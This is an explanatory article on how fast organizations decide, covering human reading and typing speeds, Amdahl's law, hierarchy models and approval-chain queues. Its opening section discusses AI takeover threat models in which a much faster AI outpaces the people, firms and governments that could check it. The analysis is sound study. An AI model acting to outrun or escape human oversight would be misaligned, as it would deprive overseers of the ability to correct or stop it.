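# Decision speed in organizations: human limits and what faster AI would change

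## The argument that organizations are no faster than their people

Decision speed in organizations is how quickly a firm, government or other organization notices an event, decides what to do and acts. A large organization can put thousands of people on a problem, but each decision still passes through individuals who read, write, talk, meet, wait for one another and sleep. Management researchers, economists and military theorists have studied the resulting delays. The subject also comes up in the debate about artificial intelligence, because software that did the same mental work many times faster would avoid most of these delays.

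The argument about speed entered that debate through the question of why no large firm or state has taken over. These organizations already draw on the thinking of thousands of people and outperform any individual at many tasks, and their goals are not those of humanity as a whole. The researcher Katja Grace raised a version of this question in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk. Grace took a common argument that advanced AI threatens human survival and substituted corporations for the AI. Nearly every step still applied, yet hardly anyone expects corporations to end humanity. Grace reasoned that the original argument should therefore include whatever keeps corporations in check, so that it applies to AI and not to firms. Grace suggested that the humans who make up corporations might rein them in somewhat, or that corporations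 might not be smart or coherent enough, but did not list speed as a possible explanation. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, extended the comparison to states because the governments of the United States and China are far larger and more powerful than any company.

### Two claims about speed

Arbital's article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives an answer that does depend on speed. Arbital is a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The article makes two separate claims about speed that are easy to confuse.

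According to this argument, a corporation has no basic speed advantage over the humans in it, "since speed does not parallelize". A thousand employees can do a thousand people's work in a day, but working together doesn't make any of them think faster.

The claim about rivals covers everyone outside the corporation. A corporation deals with other corporations of its own size, alliances of larger ones, governments, an opinionated public and trading partners it cannot do without, all made up of "humans running at equal speed". If it begins something that these groups find threatening, they can notice, confer and act about as fast as it can. A machine that thought and acted much faster might finish before people or corporations could react.

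Arbital also applies the point to a race between AI developers. Suppose the leading project is two months ahead of the next, which is a modest lead between human teams. If the leader's system then begins to think 100 times faster than a person, it can do 200 months of human thinking, or almost 17 years' worth, in those two months.

The article also gives reasons why corporations stay in check that do not depend on speed. Having more people helps with only some tasks. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than to pick its strongest player. The article considers corporate strategy more like Go. A chief executive who breaks the law for the company's benefit may also be punished personally, while much of the gain goes to other people. And most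 employees, directors and shareholders would refuse to join a plan that destroyed them along with everyone else. These other explanations make it harder to tell how much equal speed helps keep corporations in check.

### Latency, throughput and work that does not divide

An organization can be fast in two senses. Decision latency is the time from an event to the organization's action on it, including any waiting. Throughput is how much work the organization completes per unit of time, however long each item takes. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, compares corporations to a large file sent on a disk by post in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). The disk may take days to arrive, but its average data rate can be higher than that of a dial-up internet connection, which delivers the first bit almost at once and the rest slowly.

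Extra people can shorten a job if they can work on different parts of it at the same time. This is parallel work. For example, ten people can add up a thousand numbers by each summing a hundred and then combining the totals. In serial work, each step depends on the one before, so more workers do not help. Miles gives the example of a simulation that covers a thousand seconds, where nobody can start on second 100 without knowing how second 99 ended. Most real tasks include both kinds of work.

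Miles draws a somewhat stronger conclusion from this than Arbital does. A system cannot have lower latency than its slowest component (provided that every item has to pass through that component). Corporations consist of humans, so they cannot react at superhuman speed, and in practice they react more slowly than a person would. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of what makes them controllable, since even governments sometimes move fast enough to deal with them.

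The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* describe an apparent exception. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can step in at once, and Target has then responded as quickly as any individual could. But the organization did its thinking beforehand, perhaps over months or years, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put an employee there. An organization can respond quickly when it has prepared in this way, but it has to return to its slower process when a problem is new.

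Military writers treat this process as a cycle. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd held that every decision-maker repeatedly observes, orients (makes sense of what he has seen), decides and acts, a sequence known as the OODA loop. A side that completes the loop faster may be able to "turn inside" the opponent's decision cycle, a phrase used in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*. INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) warns against reducing Boyd's work to the rule that the shorter loop always wins.

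### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The EA Forum defines each in an entry of the same name. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform every existing cognitive system across a wide range of general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

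AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, says corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, although Bostrom reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but it will never write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hires.

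*Superintelligence 5* uses the search for a single fact on the internet to compare adding people with making them faster. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people would find it only a bit sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. Suppose, for illustration, that multiplying the workforce by n helps as much as making each worker faster by a factor of n to the power 0.4. Having fifty times as many workers would then help only as much as making each original worker about 4.8 times faster. Nobody knows the right exponent for most kinds of work.

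Forecasts of AI research involve the same uncertainty. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary AI companies that have the same total computing power but different numbers of researchers and amounts of serial time. The further behind someone expects a company with few researchers and little time to fall, the further ahead they should expect a company with an army of very fast automated researchers to get.

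Bostrom comments on the speed of organizations while discussing how quickly a takeoff might happen, meaning the rise of machine intelligence, or anything else, from human level to far above it. Better organization is one conceivable route, but Bostrom doubts that even a radical jump in organizational efficiency could produce anything but a slow takeoff, because organizations "operated by humans are confined to work on human timescales". The companion notes *Superintelligence 6* explain that a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom's remark does not specify how fast a human timescale is, and securities trading is an obvious candidate for an exception.

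### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers studied the problem of serial work early and developed a formula for it. In the 1960s many of them expected the next big gains to come from connecting several processors together. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, disagreed. Amdahl (1967) observed that for about ten years, some 40% of the instructions computers executed had been for "housekeeping", or managing data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. If housekeeping still takes a fifth of the original running time, the whole job can run at most five times faster, even if everything else takes no time. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times the original speed.

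The 1967 paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears Amdahl's name appears in textbooks and course pages such as UMSL's *Moore's Law*, from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, usually for a program that runs on a number of processors. It works for any process of which one part gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that became faster, s is how many times faster that part became, and S is how many times faster the whole process became. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), a limit set by the share of the original time taken by the part that did not become faster.

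In an invented example, a decision needs 20 working days, 15 for analysis and drafting and 5 for meetings and sign-off. AI takes over the analysis and drafting, and people keep the meetings and sign-off, so p is 15/20, or 0.75.

| Analysis and drafting become | Total time | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 12.5 days | 1.6 times |
| 10 times faster | 6.5 days | 3.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 5.15 days | 3.9 times |
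| instantaneous | 5 days | 4 times |

At 100 times the speed, 15 days of analysis shrink to 0.15 of a day, a little over an hour. Speeding up the analysis further can save at most that hour, and can't make the whole decision more than 4 times faster, because the meetings and sign-off still take five days. Cutting those five days to four would save far more time, bringing the total to 4.15 days and the overall gain to 4.8 times. The limit of 4 also depends on people continuing to do this work themselves. If the organization handed the meetings and sign-off to AI as well, at the same hundredfold speed, the whole decision would take 0.2 of a day, or about an hour and a half.

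Speeding up a small part of the work saves little time overall. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search product 10% faster. If Google's own staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company would save about 0.05% of its working time.

Two refinements in the 1967 paper and its 2007 reprint carry over fairly well to offices. First, Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver only 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes have to wait for each other. Second, the law assumes a job of fixed size. Justin Rattner of Intel noted beside the reprint that the serial share can become negligible when the problem grows along with the machine. Similarly, an organization with ten times the staff can work on ten 20-day decisions at once, which raises its throughput tenfold, but each decision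 still takes 20 days.

### What each claim needs

The arithmetic behind the claim about members is easier to establish than its assumptions. For the claim to hold, important decisions must contain a good deal of serial work, because a large staff could reach a decision far sooner than one person if almost all of the work could be divided. People must also do the serial work at speeds that vary little and that hiring or training cannot raise much. Finally, people must keep the serial steps, since a firm that lets software perform them no longer runs at the speed of its members. Miles's stronger version, in which organizations are slower than individuals, also requires evidence that meetings, queues and approval chains (series of people who must each agree before an action goes ahead) add substantial time of their own.

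The claim about rivals depends on relative speed, so it has to be judged separately. If every corporation and government doubled its pace, each could still answer the others as well as before. But suppose a company commits itself in a week and a legislature needs three years to pass a law. Both consist of people with the same kind of brain, yet the law may come too late. The claim requires that the decision latency of rivals, regulators and publics fit within their time to respond, meaning the time they have to notice a move, agree on an answer and act before the move can no longer be undone. It also requires that equal speed be part of what keeps organizations in check. If fear of prosecution or the weakness of corporate strategy is enough to hold companies back, they might stay in check even when they outpace everybody else.

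The argument applies to AI only if two further things are true. First, fast thinking has to produce fast action. *Superintelligence 6* mentions an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who doubts this because he thinks progress would soon have to wait on slower processes. Second, the people who respond must stay roughly as slow as they are now. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the counterargument that they may not, because AI is likely to speed up the processes by which humans take part in decisions.

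## Experiments on how fast people read, write, talk and think

The claim that an organization is no faster than its members assumes that people work at fairly similar speeds and that hiring or training cannot raise those speeds much. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption for more than a century by timing people as they read, type, speak and choose.

### Reading

Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. Textbooks long gave 300 as the normal speed. Fiction is read a little faster, at 260 words a minute, probably because its words are shorter. Reading aloud averages 183 words a minute, based on 77 studies with 5,965 participants.

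Most participants were university students, and most tests lasted only a minute or two. Students may read faster than other people. In one study, students averaged 248 words a minute and a sample from the wider community averaged 218. Brysbaert found no sign that people read faster on short tests, which gave more scattered results than long ones but no higher average.

The difficulty of the text matters more. In an experiment that Brysbaert describes, people read easy texts at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. Attention matters too. When 298 students read the same textbook chapter, those observed in a laboratory took 34 minutes and those at home took 69, with no difference in quiz scores. The home group timed themselves and took the quiz later, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that laboratory rates are closer to what people can do than to what they usually do.

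Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on speed reading in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* and found that people who skim can cover a text two to four times faster than people who read it, but understand less. *Reading and skimming clinical information* found a similar speedup among medical students, who read short case descriptions at 202 words a minute and skimmed them at 471.

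In *A Lingering Question Addressed*, Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021) had the same people read and listen to matched texts. They read at 269 words a minute on average. Their understanding of recorded speech held up at 270 words a minute but fell steeply at 315. The most likely explanation is that people need a certain time to make sense of language, whether they read it or hear it, and that their eyes are not the main limit on reading speed. If so, a better screen or a faster recording would not help much.

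### Typing and speaking

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) is the largest keystroke study. It analysed the results of 168,960 visitors to a typing-test website, who were asked to copy 15 English sentences as quickly and accurately as possible. They averaged 52 words a minute, counting any five characters as a word. People type more slowly on phones. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues) measured 36 words a minute among 37,370 volunteers.

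Typing speeds vary more than reading speeds. The fastest tenth in Dhakal and colleagues' sample typed more than about 78 words a minute and the slowest tenth less than about 26, so an employer can gain something by hiring for typing speed. Training seems to help less. People who had taken a typing course averaged 54 words a minute, compared with 49 for those who had not, although the groups may have differed in other ways. Even the fastest typists, at 120 words a minute or somewhat more, type at little more than double the average speed. These typists were all copying text. Someone who drafts a memo has to think of the sentences first, so dividing the memo's length by typing speed gives only the shortest time it could take.

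Linguists measure speech in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among 32 equally likely syllables carries five bits. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading aloud 15 texts with the same meaning in each language. They calculated each information rate by multiplying the average information in a syllable by the number of syllables spoken per second. A syllable of Vietnamese carries 8.0 bits and one of Basque 4.8, but people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. The rates therefore clustered around 39 bits a second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

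Changing the language of a meeting would therefore do little to speed it up. The figure of 39 bits per second also comes from unusually fluent speech, because the speakers had practised the texts and the researchers left out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. People who are working out what they think as they talk will convey information more slowly.

### The estimate of ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in roughly a billion. The measure counts only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a little harder does not.

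For typing, they start from an advanced typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two a second:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The last factor is the amount of information in each character. A free choice among 32 keys would carry five bits, but English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter, and a letter they could have guessed adds little information. Zheng and Meister use Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character. They note that typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, which suggests that typists depend on this predictability.

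Using Dhakal and colleagues' average typist instead of an expert lowers the rate to 4.3 bits a second. *Information Theory and Language* describes a newer experiment in which 683 people guessed the next character of English texts. Its result, between 1.2 and 1.4 bits per character, would raise the expert's rate to between 12 and 14 bits a second.

Other tasks give rates in the same region, but they vary enough that 10 bits a second is best taken as an order of magnitude. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in its starting position at about 12 bits a second, and a champion at memorizing shuffled cards managed about 18. In laboratory tests where people press the key that matches a light, the rate is about 5. The rate for reading is higher, at 28 to 45, and so is Coupé and colleagues' figure for speech, although Zheng and Meister argue that the speech figure doesn't account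 for much of the redundancy in language.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. As Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarize their argument in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought, but the unconscious control of movement, such as walking or recovering from a stumble, engages most neurons and carries most of a person's information. This is a good objection to a claim about human behaviour as a whole, but a much weaker one to a claim about office work. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the case for conscious tasks was "pretty airtight".

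For organizations, a bigger difficulty is that bits do not measure importance, so nobody can work out how long a decision should take by dividing its information content by ten bits per second. Jiang (2026) observes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation. A director who answers yes or no to a merger transmits about one bit, perhaps after months of preparation.

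Zheng and Meister also discuss why people do only one thing at a time. When two tasks compete, a person has to delay the second until the first is under way. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they cannot. A company with a thousand employees can have a thousand thoughts in parallel, but to combine them, the employees have to talk, write and read at the speeds above.

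### Speed against accuracy

A person choosing between options usually gathers evidence for a while and then commits. Committing earlier saves time but leaves less evidence, so mistakes become more common. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off.

In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that cognitive control, the processes that select what to attend to, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second. They varied how uncertain the images in a decision task were and how long people could see them, which changed how much information people had to handle per second. They based the estimate on how accuracy varied with that rate.

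*Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* reports an experiment that is closer to office work. The researchers gave 39 people 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text and then tested them on it. People answered 83% of multiple-choice questions correctly when they had 90 seconds to read, but only 59% when they had 30. Their reading speed rose only from 166 words a minute with the longer limit to 191 with the shorter one. At those speeds, people can read about 250 words in 90 seconds and 95 in 30, so the shorter limit mostly made them read less. Much of the drop in scores probably came from passages they skipped or had no time to reread.

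Some people can read faster without an obvious loss of understanding. *Adult functional (il)literacy*, an editorial, describes an Italian experiment by Zamfira and colleagues in which university students kept their accuracy when they had to read faster than usual, and the slowest readers gained the most. However, the test covered only simple points and scores were already close to the maximum, so it was unlikely to detect a loss of deeper understanding.

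In these experiments, individuals did short tasks with known right answers. Separate studies have examined whether firms that decide quickly make bad decisions.

### How fast AI models write

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English, four tokens make roughly three words. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, and about 2.5 times that in its fast mode. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens a second for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's main model. The speeds of 52.8 and 78.1 tokens a second equal about 2,400 and 3,500 words a minute, or roughly 46 and 68 times the speed of the average typist in Dhakal and colleagues' study.

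Even a model has to write serially, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Reading is much less serial, since the model can process a document's tokens in parallel. Both models accept up to a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, which would take a person more than 52 hours to read.

A model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and the user waits for that too, so tokens per second do not measure how quickly it reaches a sound judgment. *Comparison of Models*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, therefore reports time per task separately from output speed. The quickest models there are GPT-6 Luna, at 0.6 minutes per task, and GPT-6.1 Terra, at 1.1 minutes, both on their low setting. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest intelligence scores, on its two top settings. This is not a controlled test, because the models differ, but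 the pattern looks a lot like the trade-off in people, in that the best results come from models allowed to think for longer.

Somebody may also have to check the answer. A fluent mistake takes no longer to write than a correct sentence, and a person checking for it still reads at 238 words a minute.

### A 90,000-word briefing

Suppose a ministry has to deal with a briefing of 90,000 words, about the length of a novel. The table shows how long that would take at the measured rates, without breaks.

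| Task | Words per minute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One person skims it | 471 | 3.2 hours |
| One person reads it | 238 | 6.3 hours |
| One person reads it, if the text is difficult | 182 | 8.2 hours |
| One person reads it aloud | 183 | 8.2 hours |
| One person copies it on a keyboard | 52 | 29 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 writes it | about 2,400 | 38 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro writes it | about 3,500 | 26 minutes |

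One official needs about 6.3 hours to read the briefing. Ten officials who read at the same speed and each have to read all of it take just as long. An official who reads 300 words a minute, the top of Brysbaert's usual range, still needs five hours.

The ten could divide the briefing instead. Each would read 9,000 words in 38 minutes and then spend five minutes telling the others the main points, which adds 50 minutes. The group would finish in about an hour and a half, roughly four times as fast as a single reader. But each person would have read only a tenth of the text, so they could easily all miss a contradiction between the second chapter and the ninth.

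People have usually needed far longer to write a document than to read it, but the last two rows show the reverse. A model can write this briefing in 38 minutes, so an official who insists on reading every word becomes the bottleneck for the whole process. Ten models could write ten such briefings in the same time, and the official would then have 63 hours of reading.

### From individuals to organizations

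Laboratory measurements support part of the claim about members. People's reading, typing and speaking speeds seldom differ by more than a factor of three or four, and the experiments don't suggest that selection or practice could produce people who are ten times faster without a loss of understanding. Current AI models already write more than ten times as fast as a fast typist.

A participant in an experiment gets a clear task with all the necessary material, works on nothing else, and does not have to wait for anyone. Officials and managers seldom work under these conditions. The rates give the shortest time in which a person could complete a given step, but how long an organization takes to decide also depends on the number of steps, the delays between them, office hours and meetings.

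These experiments can at least show when human speed is not the main cause of a delay. A 500-word memo takes about two minutes to read. Five people who must sign it will spend about ten minutes in total reading it, even if each reads every word. If the memo takes three weeks to come back, reading accounts for very little of the delay.

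## Mathematical models of delay in hierarchies and approval chains

Economists and mathematicians have modelled two possible reasons why a decision can take far longer than the reading it requires. The first is that people need time to combine what many of them know, and the second is that requests have to wait for people who are busy with something else. The models derive how delay would behave from assumptions about how people work, but they do not measure how closely real offices fit those assumptions.

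### Radner's model of managers as processors

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modeled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged an organization by how many managers it uses and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

*Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) describes step by step the fastest arrangement of managers for a firm choosing the best of many investment projects. Each manager has an inbox and a memory that holds one project. In one unit of time, a manager takes a project from the inbox, compares it with the one in memory and keeps the better one. Adding up sales reports works the same way, with a running total in place of the best project so far.

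The firm first divides its N items equally among P managers, who need N/P steps to get through their shares. Each manager then has a single result. The managers now pair off, and one member of each pair hands over a result, which the other needs one step to combine with their own. Half the managers have then finished. The rest pair off again, and so on until one person has the answer. The number of rounds is the number of times P can be halved before it reaches one, written log₂ P, so the total delay is:

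Delay = N/P + log₂ P

For 1,024 reports, the formula gives these delays:

| Managers | Steps on own reports | Rounds of combining | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 512 | 1 | 513 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| 512 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Going from one manager to 32 cuts the delay by 987 steps. Going from 32 to 512 cuts it by only 26 more, and going from 512 to 1,024 doesn't cut it at all. Each round of combining results has to wait for the one before it, and a bigger staff needs more rounds, so the serial part of the job grows every time the staff doubles. In Amdahl's law, that part stays the same size. Total work also rises, from 1,055 steps with 32 managers to 1,535 with 512, because someone has to read each result that a colleague hands over.

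The delay also depends on who reports to whom. In the fastest arrangement, everyone processes raw reports from the start, and the top manager has one direct subordinate at every lower level. In an ordinary pyramid, senior managers sit idle until the first results reach them. By Schulte and Grüner's formulas, 32 managers who all report to one boss would take 64 steps, because the boss must process 32 results one at a time. A pyramid of 31 managers in which every boss has two subordinates would take 72 steps.

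Few companies seem to use the faster design. Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, quotes Radner as saying that AT&T called this design "skip-level reporting" but that it did not appear to be widespread. Real firms are therefore probably slower than the formula's minimum, even on work that fits the formula.

Much work doesn't fit the formula, which assumes that people can group the items in any way and still get the same result, as they can with a sum or a search for the highest value. For example, managers who divide up a long briefing can miss a contradiction between chapters.

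### Information that goes stale

In Radner's basic case, nothing changes while the managers work. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) studies firms whose circumstances change during that time. The typical firm in the paper sets its output in each period to match the total demand at its sales offices. It has to forecast that demand from past figures, and by the time managers have added up the latest ones, demand has changed.

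The central assumption is an "iron law of delay", which limits how many recent figures can enter any one decision, however many people the firm employs. If each operation takes a day and combines two inputs, a decision can use only one figure from the past day, two from the past two days, four from the past three days and eight from the past four days. A decision that uses 1,024 figures must therefore include some from as far back as 11 days, which matches the minimum of 11 steps in Radner's model. Using more recent figures about one market leaves room for fewer recent figures about another.

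Van Zandt and Radner use a merger to show how centralizing decisions can slow them down. Suppose 1,024 separate firms each have to choose the better of two projects. Each firm can assign one person to compare its two projects, and all the firms finish in one period. If the firms merge and want the best 1,024 of all 2,048 projects, they need more than ten periods, even with unlimited staff.

Delay can limit how large an organization should grow. In one case that Van Zandt and Radner analyse, demand in each market varies independently, and the average cost per market eventually rises as the firm grows. A large firm cannot avoid this by having each division copy the methods of a small firm, because head office would still have to combine the divisions' forecasts, which would age in the meantime. Letting the divisions decide separately would in effect split the firm into several firms.

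But delay need not limit a firm's size. When markets follow a common trend, a few recent reports can serve for all of them, and a larger firm spreads the cost of processing those reports over more markets. Independent fluctuations in each market also partly cancel out in the firm's total. Under some assumptions, these advantages outweigh the effects of delay, and costs per market keep falling as the firm grows. Van Zandt (1999) found in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing as a Model of Organizations* that this kind of processing has no single measure of delay, because the firm can combine a little recent information with a lot of older information.

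### What faster managers would change

A large organization can also let lower offices make some of the decisions. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, compared a central office that allocates resources directly to every shop with one that allocates them to divisions, which then divide their share among their own shops. With 1,024 shops, a single central office acts on information that is 14 periods old. With 32 divisions of 32 shops each, the divisions act on information 9 periods old, but the centre's information is 18 periods old. The extra layer adds only about 4% to the total calculation.

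*Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002) examines which hierarchy works best as conditions change. The best hierarchies are smaller and more decentralized internally when the environment changes faster, and larger and more centralized when managers process information faster.

Both results follow from one feature of the model. An office's information loses a fixed share of its value in each period of delay, so what matters is how long managers take relative to how fast things change. Doubling the managers' speed has the same effect on the value of information as halving the pace of change. Suppose, for illustration, that information loses 5% of its remaining value per period. Applied to the delays of 9 and 14 periods, this gives:

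| Speed of managers | Value left when a division decides | Value left when a single central office decides |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63% | 49% |
| 2 times faster | 79% | 70% |
| 10 times faster | 95% | 93% |

Delegating preserves a good deal of value at normal speed but hardly any at ten times that speed, so the firm has less reason to delegate. At the higher speed, head office can also coordinate more shops before its information is too old to justify the salaries of the people who process it. Those salaries are why the firm's size is limited in this model, and there is no limit if managers cost nothing.

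The model's result is the same whatever makes managers faster. AI that let them do every task in a tenth of the time would, in the model, favour larger and more centralized organizations, provided it sped up every office and every stage of the work, including reading reports, combining them and passing decisions back down. A tool that only helped with drafting would leave most of the delay in place. The cost of each task must also not rise, although managers' pay can rise in proportion to their speed. The model assumes identical managers and statistically similar shops, and it leaves out trade between separate organizations, which is another way to coordinate.

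Finally, the environment must not speed up too. Van Zandt expected it to, because when information processing gets faster, every firm's competitive environment also changes faster. If managers and the environment both become ten times faster, the values in the table's ten-times row return to those in the first row.

Early evidence did not show the simple effect. Van Zandt and Radner cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (1994) that linked information technology to smaller firms, and a 1998 study by Brynjolfsson and Hitt that linked it to more decentralized decisions within firms. Either a faster-changing environment or a fault in the model could explain both findings, and correlations from the 1990s are not enough to tell which.

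A larger hierarchy in Van Zandt's sense coordinates more shops and does not necessarily employ more managers. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, looked at the number of managers separately. In their model a firm makes the same forecast throughout but chooses how many reports to base it on. More reports average out more of the errors in each one, but take longer to combine. If managers cost nothing and the firm starts a new forecast every period, the expected squared error is:

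Error = (error of one report)/n + (change per period) × log₂ n

Here n is the number of reports, rounded so that log₂ n is a whole number of periods. With invented values of 16 for the error of one report and 4 for the change per period, the firm does best with 2 or 4 reports, and the total error is 12. If managers become four times faster, the environment changes a quarter as much during each task, so the change per period falls to 1. The firm then does best with 8 or 16 reports, and the total error falls to 5.

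When managers have to be paid, the best number of them first rises and then falls as the environment changes more slowly relative to how fast they work. It eventually falls because a few managers can keep up with a slow enough environment. Technology that makes managers faster could therefore lead a firm to coordinate more activities with fewer of them.

### Specialization and throughput

Managers in Radner's model are interchangeable, but real employees get quicker at handling the kinds of information they see often. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, weighed this gain against the time people need to absorb what colleagues send them. Suppose one person would need ten hours to handle a legal file and a technical file, five for each. Two specialists might take three hours each, but one would then have to read the other's report. If reading it takes two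 hours, the total is eight hours of work, two fewer than one person would need. If it takes five, the total is 11 hours, and using one generalist would have taken less work. In Bolton and Dewatripont's model, efficient networks are centralized, and managers delegate only when they are overloaded.

The best design for a steady flow of work can differ from the one that answers a single question soonest. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) illustrates this with batches of four items, each taking one unit of time to process.

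| Arrangement | Delay per batch | Total work per batch | Time between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two managers, one reporting to the other | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Three managers, two reporting to the third | 4 | 6 | 2 |

A firm that goes from one manager to three finishes twice as many batches, but each batch takes just as long, so its decision latency does not improve.

### Approval chains as queues

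In the models so far, delay comes from the work itself. A request for approval often spends most of its time waiting for somebody to look at it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for the average time a request spends at one approver's desk, including the wait:

T = s/(1 − ρ)

Here s is the average time the approver needs for a request, and ρ (rho) is the load, the share of working time the approver is busy. The formula applies when requests arrive at random, the approver handles them in the order they arrive, and many requests are short while a few are very long.

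The formula can be derived from two equations. When a new request arrives, an average of L others are already at the desk. Each request, including the new one, takes s on average, so T = s(L + 1). L also equals the arrival rate λ multiplied by the average time T that each request stays, so L = λT. Substituting this into the first equation gives T = s + λsT. Since λs is the load ρ, solving for T gives the formula.

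If an approver needs an hour per request and is busy 90% of the time, the average request spends 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 hours with that approver, nine of them waiting. A request that needs five such approvals in sequence takes 50 working hours, or more than six eight-hour days, for five hours of work.

The delay rises steeply as requests increase:

| Requests per 100 working hours | Load | Time at each desk | Time for five desks |
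|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| 80 | 80% | 5 hours | 25 hours |
| 90 | 90% | 10 hours | 50 hours |
| 95 | 95% | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| 99 | 99% | 100 hours | 500 hours |

Increasing the number of requests by 10%, from 90 to 99, makes the delay ten times as long. At 100 requests or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as requests keep coming at that rate. This matters wherever AI lets people submit more requests but the approvers work no faster.

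In this model, a two-minute memo could take weeks to approve because its wait depends on the work ahead of it in the queue. If the other tasks take an hour each and the approvers are busy 90% of the time, the memo waits nine hours at each desk, or about 45 hours across five desks. If they are busy 96% of the time, the total rises to 120 hours, or three weeks of eight-hour days.

An organization can remove much of this delay by keeping spare capacity, without anyone having to think faster. If a second approver shares the work at each desk, the average time per desk drops from 10 hours to 1.25, and the chain takes a little over six hours. If each approver instead worked twice as fast and requests did not increase, the chain would take about 4.5 hours, an 11-fold improvement. But if the number of requests also doubled, the load would return to 90% and the chain would take 25 hours.

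Sending each request to all five approvers at once would also shorten the delay, if none needs to see the others' answers first. The average time until the last one responds would be at most about 23 hours.

The figure of 50 hours depends heavily on the assumption that some requests take much longer than others. If every request took exactly an hour, the average time at the first desk would be 5.5 hours. Requests would then leave that desk at least an hour apart, so they would never wait at the other four, and the whole chain would take 9.5 hours. Real approval times probably lie between these two cases. To use the model, an office would have to measure both the average of these times and how much they vary.

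Beggs (2001), in *Queues and Hierarchies*, modelled organizations in which less skilled workers deal with most tasks and pass on those they cannot handle. This layering can save money, but the harder tasks may take longer because they go through several layers. Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, notes that when an organization in Beggs's model needs to work faster, it may be cheaper to shorten the queues at the lower levels by hiring more workers there than to remove layers.

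### Errors, conflicting interests and politics

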